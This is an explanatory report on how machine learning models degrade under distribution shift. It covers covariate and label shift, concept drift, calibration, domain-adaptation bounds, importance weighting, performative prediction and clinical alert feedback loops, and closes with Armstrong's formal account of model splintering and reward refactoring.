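# Distribution shift and concept splintering: how machine learning models degrade after deployment

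## How training data and deployment data can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a hospital may use a risk score built from another country's patient data, or an email provider may use a filter built from last year's mail. Such models can predict less accurately than they did in testing. How often this happens, and how badly, depends a good deal on what has changed, so much of the research aims to distinguish kinds of change. A further problem, model splintering, arises when the concepts people used to define the task no longer refer clearly to one thing in the new setting.

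Most of the models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples that each pair an input with its correct answer. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its outputs closely match the answers. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the answer is "spam" or "legitimate". By convention, X stands for the input and Y for the answer.

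### One distribution, written two ways

In spam filtering, the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability that the next message has a certain text X and a certain label Y, spam or not spam. Textbook methods assume that training and test data come from the same joint distribution, as Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) note in the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. If data in use also come from that distribution, developers can set aside a tenth of their examples, run the finished model on them, and take the error rate as a fair estimate of the error rate in use. Otherwise, they have measured the error on a different population from the one the model will be used on. In the opening chapter of the same book, Amos Storkey gives the example of a consultancy selling network intrusion detection software built from data four years old. The buyer cannot tell from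 the old test results whether the software still works.

The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The bar means "given". Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail. We can calculate the chance that a message is spam and contains "free" in two ways. Starting from the answer, we multiply the share of mail that is spam by the share of spam that contains the word, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Starting from the input, we multiply the share of all mail that contains the word (22%) by the share of those messages that are spam (about 91%), which also gives 0.2. Each calculation separates out different quantities that might change.

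### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) If a user joins a dozen mailing lists, newsletters might go from a tenth of the inbox to half of it, but any given newsletter is as likely to be spam as before. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk associated with that habit.

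In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, spam may become more or less common while the content of spam and of legitimate mail does not change. These swings can be large. Tom Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) combined one man's archive of the spam he received in 2002 with Fawcett's own saved mail from that year. In this composite inbox, the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. In one person's actual inbox, which its owner tracked daily for a month, the share ranged from 32% to 90%.

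Label shift also changes P(Y | X). With the word frequencies above, a message containing "free" is spam with probability 82% when spam makes up 32% of the mail, and 99% when spam makes up 90%, even though nobody has changed how they write.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same input calls for a different answer. For example, in Fawcett's archive, words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam became common. In one week of 2002 these words arrived in a burst, and a message containing them that a good filter should have let through earlier was now probably a fraud.

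These definitions unavoidably overlap. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that Bayes' rule ties the four pieces together, so a change in any one forces a change in at least one other. It is therefore safest to treat each name as a claim about what has stayed the same, and that claim usually needs outside knowledge. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) is about estimating the share of each class in unlabeled data, and under its assumptions the data alone are not enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. If an operator notices more messages containing "free", spam may have increased, or the mix of mail may have changed for some other reason.

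*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses causation to settle such cases. It limits covariate shift to problems where the input causes the answer, and label shift to problems where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Spam fits the second pattern fairly well, since the sender's purpose comes before the text.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than single ones, and so hard that they called them impossible to solve for the time being. More recently, however, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write in *Drift Happens* that the different kinds of shift rarely occur alone. In Fawcett's mailboxes, for example, the amount of spam and its wording changed in the same year. Cases with only one kind of shift are mostly useful for reasoning and for building experiments.

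### A term with several meanings

Authors disagree about what "concept drift" covers. Bayram and colleagues use it for any change in P(X, Y), including covariate shift and label shift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) follows that usage, as do Fernando and Komninos (2026) in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift on the Performance*, a paper on phishing detection. Holzinger and Colletti restrict the term to changes in P(Y | X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" and also require P(X) to stay the same where inputs cause answers. Many papers call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y | X) "real drift", a distinction set out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026). But *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(X | Y).

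The term "covariate shift" has also been defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected conflicting definitions, including one from a co-author's earlier paper that requires P(Y | X) to change, although P(Y | X) stays the same under the usual definition.

In this report, "distribution shift" is the general term, and "concept drift" means that the same input calls for a different answer. A change in P(Y | X) that occurs only because one answer has become more common counts as label shift. Many researchers who attribute a model's decline to concept drift never measured P(Y | X), so it is worth checking which sense of the term they meant.

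### Out-of-distribution data

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that people using the term have to specify which distribution they mean, depending on the application. It also notes that most detection research applies the term only to data from new classes, such as a photograph of an animal that was in none of the training categories. Ordinary spam in an unfamiliar style is out-of-distribution for a spam filter under the general definition, but not under this narrower one, because spam is not a new class.

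There is often no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a single example is out-of-distribution. Some benchmarks had counted pictures labeled "African bush elephant" as out-of-distribution because the label was new, although the training set already had "African elephant". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring an image's distance from the training set instead. They used about a thousand image categories as the training set and sorted images from a much larger collection by their distance from it, with eight levels for content and eight for style. Six of the eight detection methods they compared became much better at telling new images from familiar ones as the content grew more distant, while the other two hardly changed.

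Saying that a model "fails out-of-distribution" is nearly meaningless without stating the kind and degree of shift. For a filter trained on English mail, next month's English mail is slightly out-of-distribution, while Portuguese mail is much further from the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so any claim of robustness must also specify the shift.

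### Patterns of change over time

Shifts also differ in how they arrive. In a sudden shift, one distribution replaces another at a single point in time. Fawcett reports that in April 2003 spammers began to advertise playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and that the campaign flooded inboxes and died away within weeks. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the abrupt change in consumer behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

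In a gradual change, old and new patterns coexist for a time while the new one becomes more common. This is roughly what happens when one spammer after another adopts the same trick of splitting up words with stray punctuation. Many authors distinguish this from incremental change, where a single pattern changes in small steps. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives credit card fraud as an example of incremental change. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and some researchers treat incremental change as a type of gradual change.

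Recurring change brings back an earlier pattern. In the 2002 archive, the word "christmas" surged at the end of the year, as it presumably does every year. Sources also disagree on whether this counts as drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* lists the seasons as an example of recurrence, while *Learning from Data Streams* excludes them on the grounds that hot summers are part of the concept and people can foresee them. In practice, it matters whether the training data span a full cycle. A filter trained only on mail from March to June would have no December examples to learn from, a gap that training on three whole years would fill.

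Real data streams mix all of these. Fawcett describes spam as overlapping constant, periodic and episodic patterns, combined with deliberate evasion by spammers.

### How researchers measure performance

Whether a shift has made a model worse depends partly on how its performance is measured. Two properties matter for any model that outputs probabilities: discrimination, which is how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, and calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies.

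Analysts commonly summarise calibration by fitting the equation logit(q) = α + β logit(p), where p is the predicted probability, q is the actual frequency, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log odds. The calibration slope is β and the calibration intercept is α. To check whether predictions are too high or too low on average, analysts usually fix β at 1 and estimate α.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
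|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases the model classifies correctly | 93 right verdicts on 100 emails: 93% |
| Mean squared error | Average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth | Predictions of 4.5 and 2 for true values of 4 and 3: (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Spam scores 0.9 and 0.4, legitimate mail 0.6 and 0.1: three of four pairs in the right order, 0.75 |
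| Calibration slope | Spread of the predictions; ideal value 1, and below 1 means too extreme | Slope 0.5, intercept 0: of messages at "90%", 75% are spam; of those at "10%", 25% are |
| Calibration intercept | Average level of the predictions; ideal value 0, and negative means too high | Intercept −1.1, slope 1: of messages at "50%", 25% are spam |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these metrics and the easiest to misread. If 90% of mail is spam, a filter that discards every message is 90% accurate. Accuracy also changes with the proportion of each class, even if the filter's behavior on each class stays the same. A filter that catches 95% of spam and passes 99% of legitimate mail is 97.7% accurate when spam is 32% of the total and 95.4% accurate when spam is 90%. A pure label shift does not change AUROC, which depends only on how scores are distributed within each class.

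AUROC, by contrast, measures how well a model ranks cases but doesn't detect probabilities that are too high or too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though doctors who relied on the numbers would then advise women at extreme risk against the more thorough surgery. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a real example in *Calibration*. Two British scores for heart disease had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, in a validation on two million patients. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

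The 2019 paper also describes a model that was tested in a new setting. The model's developers fitted it to 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had obstructed coronary arteries. Other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had the condition. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and, on the whole, too high. A rise in the share of sick patients alone would have made a well-calibrated model's predictions too low, so something else must have differed as well. Comparing only the two percentages would therefore have wrongly suggested that the predictions were too low.

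### Fixed models in a changing setting

Most deployed models stay the same between updates. Their parameters are fixed, so an email that a filter scored 0.8 on launch day will still score 0.8 three years later. If such a model's measured performance changes, the cause must be a change in the cases it receives, the instruments and software that record them, or the answers that people regard as correct, or else chance variation in which cases the testers drew. The exceptions include filters that adjust themselves with every message a user reports and, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention, medical models that hospitals update continuously.

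Changes in a model's surroundings alone can make its predictions much worse. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) includes a classifier that predicts which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, will attract many responses and views. The researchers trained it once and tested it every week for a year. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so by the end it tended to rank unpopular questions above popular ones. The researchers attributed the decline to changing topics, language and user behaviour. Because this is one classifier on one network of forums, the result doesn't show how common such falls are.

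A fall of this kind is deterioration, the drop in a fixed model's performance since launch. It does not show the adaptation gain, which is how much better a newly trained model would have done on the same questions. If the answers had become harder to predict, a new model might also have done poorly.

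## What theory says about when a shift raises error

Pure covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, can raise a fixed model's error even when everything the model learned is still true. Suppose a spam filter errs on 2% of easy messages and 20% of hard ones. At launch 90% of the mail is easy, so the total error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A year later the user has joined many mailing lists, and only 60% of the mail is easy. The total error is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%.

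The provider then trains a new filter on recent mail, and its error is 8.9%. The old filter's deterioration is 5.4 percentage points (9.2 − 3.8), but the adaptation gain is only 0.3 points (9.2 − 8.9). Most of the extra errors come from messages that neither filter can sort reliably, so retraining removes few of them. The provider would probably do better to ask the user about those messages.

Many benchmarks report only the fall in accuracy, which combines these two quantities. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) propose dividing the old model's accuracy on later data by the accuracy of a model trained on that later data. One of their tests involves predicting gender from portraits of American high school students taken between 1930 and 2013. Around 1970, one method's accuracy was about 99% on pictures from the training period and 77% on later ones, but the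 ratio was close to 90%. That implies that freshly trained models reached only about 86% on the later pictures, so roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder pictures and 9 from an outdated model. Iovine and colleagues reasonably attribute the drop largely to harder data, but 9 points is still a substantial gain from adaptation.

An adaptation gain can also occur without any deterioration. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016–2017 training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, a slight improvement on this measure. Versions retrained every six months averaged 0.893. Anyone watching only the old model's AUROC would have seen no reason to retrain it. However, the average daily error in its forecasts of how many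 beds the hospital would need went from almost zero on the training data to more than seven beds.

### Label shift and calibration

Label shift is one possible cause of this combination of good ranking and bad totals. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a model gives 100 patients a score of 50%. The score is accurate, so 50 of them are ill. Prevalence then falls to 5%, while ill patients and healthy patients each look the same as before. In a population of the same size, there are half as many ill patients, so 25 of them get this score. Healthy patients rise from 90% to 95% of the population, so about 53 of them get this score. About 32% of the patients with this score (25 of 78) are now ill, but the model's output is still 50%.

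The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

new odds = old odds × (5/95) / (10/90) ≈ old odds × 0.47

A score of 90% should therefore become 81%, and a score of 10% should become 5%. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The calibration slope is still 1, and the calibration intercept falls to ln(0.47), or about −0.75.

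An operator who knows the new prevalence can correct every score with this one multiplication, without retraining. In the meantime, whether the error matters depends on how people use the scores. Discrimination is enough for deciding whom to see first, as *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* notes, while forecasts of total admissions need calibration. Treatment cutoffs, like the one in the earlier heart disease example, also need calibration.

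### A bound on error in a new setting

The calculations so far relied on knowing the error rate for each kind of input, or the new prevalence. Someone moving a filter from one user's inbox to another's usually has neither. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a limit on the new error that depends as far as possible on things people can measure without labels. They call the original setting the source (S) and the new one the target (T). For any classifier h of a given type, such as all linear classifiers, they prove that

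ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error in the target setting, which we want to know, and ε_S(h) is its error in the source setting, which the developers can estimate from their labeled data.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the source and target inputs are for this type of classifier. Two classifiers of the type may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two rates of disagreement for any pair. Estimating d requires no labels because it depends only on whether the classifiers disagree, not on which one is correct.

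The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the type can achieve. If λ is large, no single classifier does well on both the source and the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On target inputs, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. They disagree on target inputs at most ½ d more often than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up shows that the target error of h is at most ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

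In practice the limit is often very loose. When people estimate d from samples, the limit must include an allowance for sampling error, which depends on the classifier's VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility). For a linear classifier with nine input features, the VC dimension is 10. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs from each setting and 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula then gives an allowance of about 57 percentage points, which is more than the 50% error of a coin toss.

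A large shift raises the upper bound on error, but the actual error can still fall. In the opening example, the share of hard messages rises from 10% to 40%. If two filters of the relevant type disagree on exactly the hard messages, ½ d is 30 points. The bound is then 33.8% plus λ, although the actual error is 9.2%. If the share of hard messages instead falls from 40% to 10%, the divergence is the same, because it is symmetric, and the bound is 39.2% plus λ. But the actual error falls from 9.2% to 3.8%.

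So a large divergence raises the upper bound on target error, but the error itself may still be low. Introductions to the subject are sometimes unclear about this. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) presents a closely related bound and concludes that the larger the divergence and the joint error, the less a source classifier will generalize. That may be true on average, but it doesn't follow from the inequality, so showing it would take experiments.

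A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low target error either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making source and target inputs more alike may not help if no classifier has a low error on both. In that case λ is large, and nobody can compute it without labels from the target setting.

### Why unlabeled inputs cannot reveal pure concept drift

Suppose newsletters make up 20% of a user's mail, and the user likes them. The spam filter lets them all through and misclassifies 3% of the mail, none of it newsletters. Then the user starts to regard newsletters as spam. The same mail keeps arriving, but the filter's error is now 23%. The divergence between the old and new inputs is zero, so the change appears only in λ, which is at least 20% because any filter classifies a newsletter the same way in both periods and must be wrong in one of them.

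No monitor that uses only the incoming mail can detect this change. If P(X) has not changed, unlabeled messages from before and after come from the same distribution, so any statistic computed from them, including the filter's own scores, also has the same distribution. A drift detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will also raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks after the user changes their mind. Even a handful of complaints from the user would help, whereas more unlabeled messages or a better detector would not.

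Pure cases like this are probably uncommon. When the "Nigerian money" scam spread, the wording of the mail changed along with the right response to it, so a detector could have detected the change in wording. But that change alone could just as easily have been harmless.

In medicine, two patients with identical records can have different prospects. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists differences in standards of care, intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biological factors as possible causes of concept shift between medical centers. These differences may not appear in a model's inputs.

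Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in labeling between settings to be small in practice. This seems reasonable for their main example, in which users mostly agree on what spam is. But it is an assumption about the application, and someone has to check it with labels.

### Importance weighting

If we are willing to assume that there is no concept drift, unlabeled inputs become much more useful. Importance weighting is a method for correcting covariate shift that gives each training example the weight

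w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

which is how common the input is in the target setting relative to the source. In the opening example, easy messages get a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 and hard ones a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The weighted error on the launch data is 0.9 × 0.67 × 2% + 0.1 × 4 × 20% = 9.2%. That is the later error, obtained without any labels from the later year. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that the model concentrates on the inputs it will meet.

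Whether training with weights produces a better model depends on what the model can represent. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a classic result by Hidetoshi Shimodaira from 2000. If the model can represent the true relation between inputs and answers, ordinary training finds it given enough data, and weighting is unnecessary. If the model is too simple, weighting matters. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve follows the curve best where most of the data lie, so the best line changes when the inputs move. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that the same distinction holds for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both simple and very flexible models.

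This result also helps explain when covariate shift leaves an adaptation gain. If a model has already learned the true relation across the whole range of inputs, new data won't improve it, however much its error has risen. New data can improve a model that approximates the relation only near its training data. Real models are trained on limited data and are never exactly right, so most cases presumably fall in between.

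Adding importance weights to the standard training setup for a large neural network may change very little. Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that the weights affected a network early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the positive training examples from the negative ones. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this to the usual loss functions, which penalize errors in training. Their penalty shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. The weights regained their effect with a loss that shrinks more slowly.

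Even for simpler models, weighting fails in several common situations. One is a lack of overlap between the training and target inputs. If the training data contain no Portuguese mail, there are no Portuguese examples to give more weight to. Weighting also requires a sample of the target inputs, and developers of many medical models don't know which hospitals will use them. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models* notes that most weighting methods assume this information is available during development.

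Large weights also make the result depend on a few examples. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². With 1,000 launch messages, 100 of them hard, the weights above give an effective sample size of 500. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been hard, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 61. One mislabeled hard message would then shift the estimated error by four percentage points. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the known guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, and that this often fails in practice.

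Importance weighting gets harder as the number of input features grows. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights have to reflect changes in every feature, including those irrelevant to the answer. If the typical length of email signatures changes, the weights change too and the estimates become noisier, even if signature length has no bearing on spam and the developer knows the weights exactly.

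Their remedy is to compute the weights from a few compressed features meant to keep everything in the inputs that is relevant to the answer. Their upper limit on the excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+p)), where n is the number of examples, p is the number of features and β describes how smooth the relevant functions are. For β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, a thousand times more data lowers the limit by only about 12% with 100 features, but by 78% with five compressed features. However, compression can discard something relevant, and then the relation between the compressed inputs and the answers may differ between the two settings.

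*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a cruder option, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This moves the weights toward 1, which reduces the noise but corrects less of the shift.

### Predictions that change the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies shifts that the model itself causes, unlike the shifts discussed so far, which all come from outside the model. In its opening example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

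D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises when the operator deploys a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants would default 70% of the time at the standard interest rate, and the other half 30% of the time. The bank adjusts its rates to predicted risk, which raises the actual risk by one point for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and lowers it by one point for every 10 points below. The model first predicts 70% for the risky half, and 72% of them default. After retraining it predicts 72%, and 72.2% default. With further retraining,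 the predicted and actual rates soon settle at about 72.2%, the stable point.

The optimal model, however, predicts a 75% chance of default for the risky half, of whom 72.5% then default. Its predictions are slightly off for both groups, but its average squared error is lower because the predictions push the groups' default rates further apart. This makes outcomes easier to predict but not necessarily better for borrowers.

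Retraining settled quickly here because each change in the model produced a change in outcomes only a tenth as large. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε is how far the data move for a given change in the parameters. The constant γ (strong convexity) measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The constant β (smoothness) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

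Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples in which retraining never converges when any one of these conditions fails. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence assuming strong convexity only in the predictions, but it needs a stronger assumption about how the data respond to the model.

Decisions based on a cutoff also violate the conditions, because a tiny change in a score can change what happens to a person. Suppose a school helps its pupils whenever their predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, and take the extreme case where help always works and everyone drops out without it. If the model predicts 100%, the school helps and nobody drops out. Retrained on that year, the model predicts 0%, so the school offers no help and everyone drops out. The predictions then alternate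 forever, as in an example in *Performative Prediction*. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that pupils' chances of graduating jump at such a cutoff, though by much less than in this example.

In cases like this, no single stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can still be stable, however people respond to the predictions. The mixture consists of the successive models produced by any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This is a strong result about runaway feedback, but stability doesn't guarantee good outcomes. In the school example, a stable mixture would predict a risk close to 50% every year, sometimes just above the cutoff and sometimes just below, and about half the pupils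 would drop out. A model that always predicted 100% would have the worst possible performative risk, but every pupil would stay in school. Stability doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Like the imaginary school, hospitals use many models to prevent the outcome that the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for patients with sepsis that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and in many cases the blood pressure never drops. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 60%, and treatment prevents two thirds of the 60 expected episodes. Only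 20 patients then have an episode, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold.

Retraining on these outcomes can be dangerous because the new model would give similar patients a risk of 20%, which is their risk with the treatment that the old alert prompted. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to concluding that nobody needs the influenza vaccine because influenza rates are low in a vaccinated population. They show that repeated updating may settle at a score that matches patients' risk after clinicians have responded to it. If a one-point rise in the score near this point lowers the actual risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values. They argue that neither result is desirable.

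The apparent decline can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated clinicians who treated additional patients because of a model's alerts. When treatment worked, the patient's recorded outcome changed. The AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model still predicted risk without treatment equally well. In further simulations, when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity (the share of events that the model flags) was off by about 40% of its true value. The definition used here counts this as deterioration, even though the patients are better off.

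Stable performance can likewise hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The hospital starts to reserve the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped. They die sooner than they did with treatment, and because the model had already predicted shorter survival for them, its AUROC goes up. In the paper's simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any outcomes, so it is useless for deciding on treatment.

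A hospital could find out what a falling AUROC means by withholding the alerts from randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the others. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once staff have come to rely on the alerts. They instead estimate how many events the additional treatment prevented and use that estimate to correct the performance figures. In their simulations, the corrected sensitivity was close to the true value, but the method depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which can be hard to get from ordinary patient records.

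## Model splintering: when a concept stops picking out one thing

Error rates, importance weights and bounds on error all assume that every input has a correct answer, even if nobody has recorded it yet, but sometimes there isn't one. Until the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

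They call this kind of breakdown model splintering. In their view, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features, and the concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The concept of death, for example, was usually extended to mean brain death, and it would have to be extended again if a technology could rebuild brains.

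The same could happen to "spam". Suppose every unwanted sales message in a filter's training data was sent in identical form to thousands of people. Then a company starts writing a separate pitch to each recipient. The new messages are unsolicited but aren't bulk mail, and the people who labeled the training data never had to decide which of those two properties mattered.

### Models and refinements

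Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Concept Extrapolation*, had earlier worked out a formal version of the idea. Armstrong defines a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the color of an object. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, each described by its feature values. Q is a probability distribution used to predict some features from others. A "model" in this sense can be a trained classifier, a physical theory, or a person's everyday picture of their work.

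For an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of these from the other three. E contains the ordinary conditions under which the law works well.

A refinement M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} covers everything the old model covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make this precise, Armstrong uses a map q that takes environments from a part of E′, called E′₀, back to environments in E. Every old environment must correspond to at least one new one. We can then translate the new model's predictions into the old model's terms:

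Q′₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q′(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here E₁ and E₂ are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that q maps into E₁. M′ is a refinement if Q′₀ is at least as good as Q.

A refined model of gases might add the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs from one gas to another, so that it can use the more accurate van der Waals equation. Unlike the old model, the new one distinguishes a tank of nitrogen from a tank of carbon dioxide with the same pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. q drops the extra feature. If the goal is to keep the pressure below some limit, the change causes no problem, because pressure is still a feature and means the same thing.

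Armstrong also counts as a refinement any extension of E that keeps the same features, such as the move from a training environment to a larger test environment.

### Carrying a goal into a richer model

A reward function R gives each environment a number that expresses how well it meets some goal. If we refine the model, we need a new reward function R′ that applies to the new environments. R′ is a refactoring of R if it gives the same values wherever the old model applied:

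R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every e′ in E′₀

Armstrong illustrates this with objects from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*. Workers in an imaginary factory sort "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped, from "rubes", which are red cubes. Bleggs are also furry and usually glow in the dark, while rubes are smooth and usually don't. Suppose for now that there are no exceptions.

A simple model of the factory has only the features "red" and "smooth", and R counts the red objects. A refinement adds "cube" and "dark". Counting red objects is still a refactoring of R, but so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because every rube has all four features. Any weighted sum of these counts also works if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples is

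R′ = cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

This gives each rube 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 point and each blegg none, so it counts rubes perfectly even though it penalizes redness.

This refinement causes no splintering. The new model can describe a blue cube but gives blue cubes zero probability, so the refactorings agree about every object that can occur. Finer distinctions can also be harmless. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, we can still get the old total by counting the red and reddish-purple objects together.

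### When the continuations disagree

Now suppose the training data contain 100 red cubes and 100 blue eggs. After deployment, the conveyor belt brings the same 200 objects plus 30 red eggs and 20 blue cubes. All the eggs are furry and glow, and all the cubes are smooth and dark.

| What R′ counts | Total in training (200 objects) | Total in use (250 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 100 | 130 |
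| Cubes | 100 | 120 |
| Objects that are red and cubes | 100 | 100 |
| Objects that are red or cubes | 100 | 150 |
| Armstrong's weighted sum | 100 | 110 |

Each row fits the training data perfectly. The totals for red objects and for cubes differ by only 10, but the two rules classify 50 objects differently, namely all the red eggs and all the blue cubes. If there had been 25 of each, the totals would have matched despite those differences, so an operator who tracks only the number of flagged cases could miss them. The weighted sum gives even stranger results, with −1 point for each red egg and 2 points for each blue cube.

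A classifier that learned to go by color makes no errors in training. In use, its accuracy is 100% if "rube" means a red object and 80% if it means a cube. We can't determine which figure is right from the classifier or its training data.

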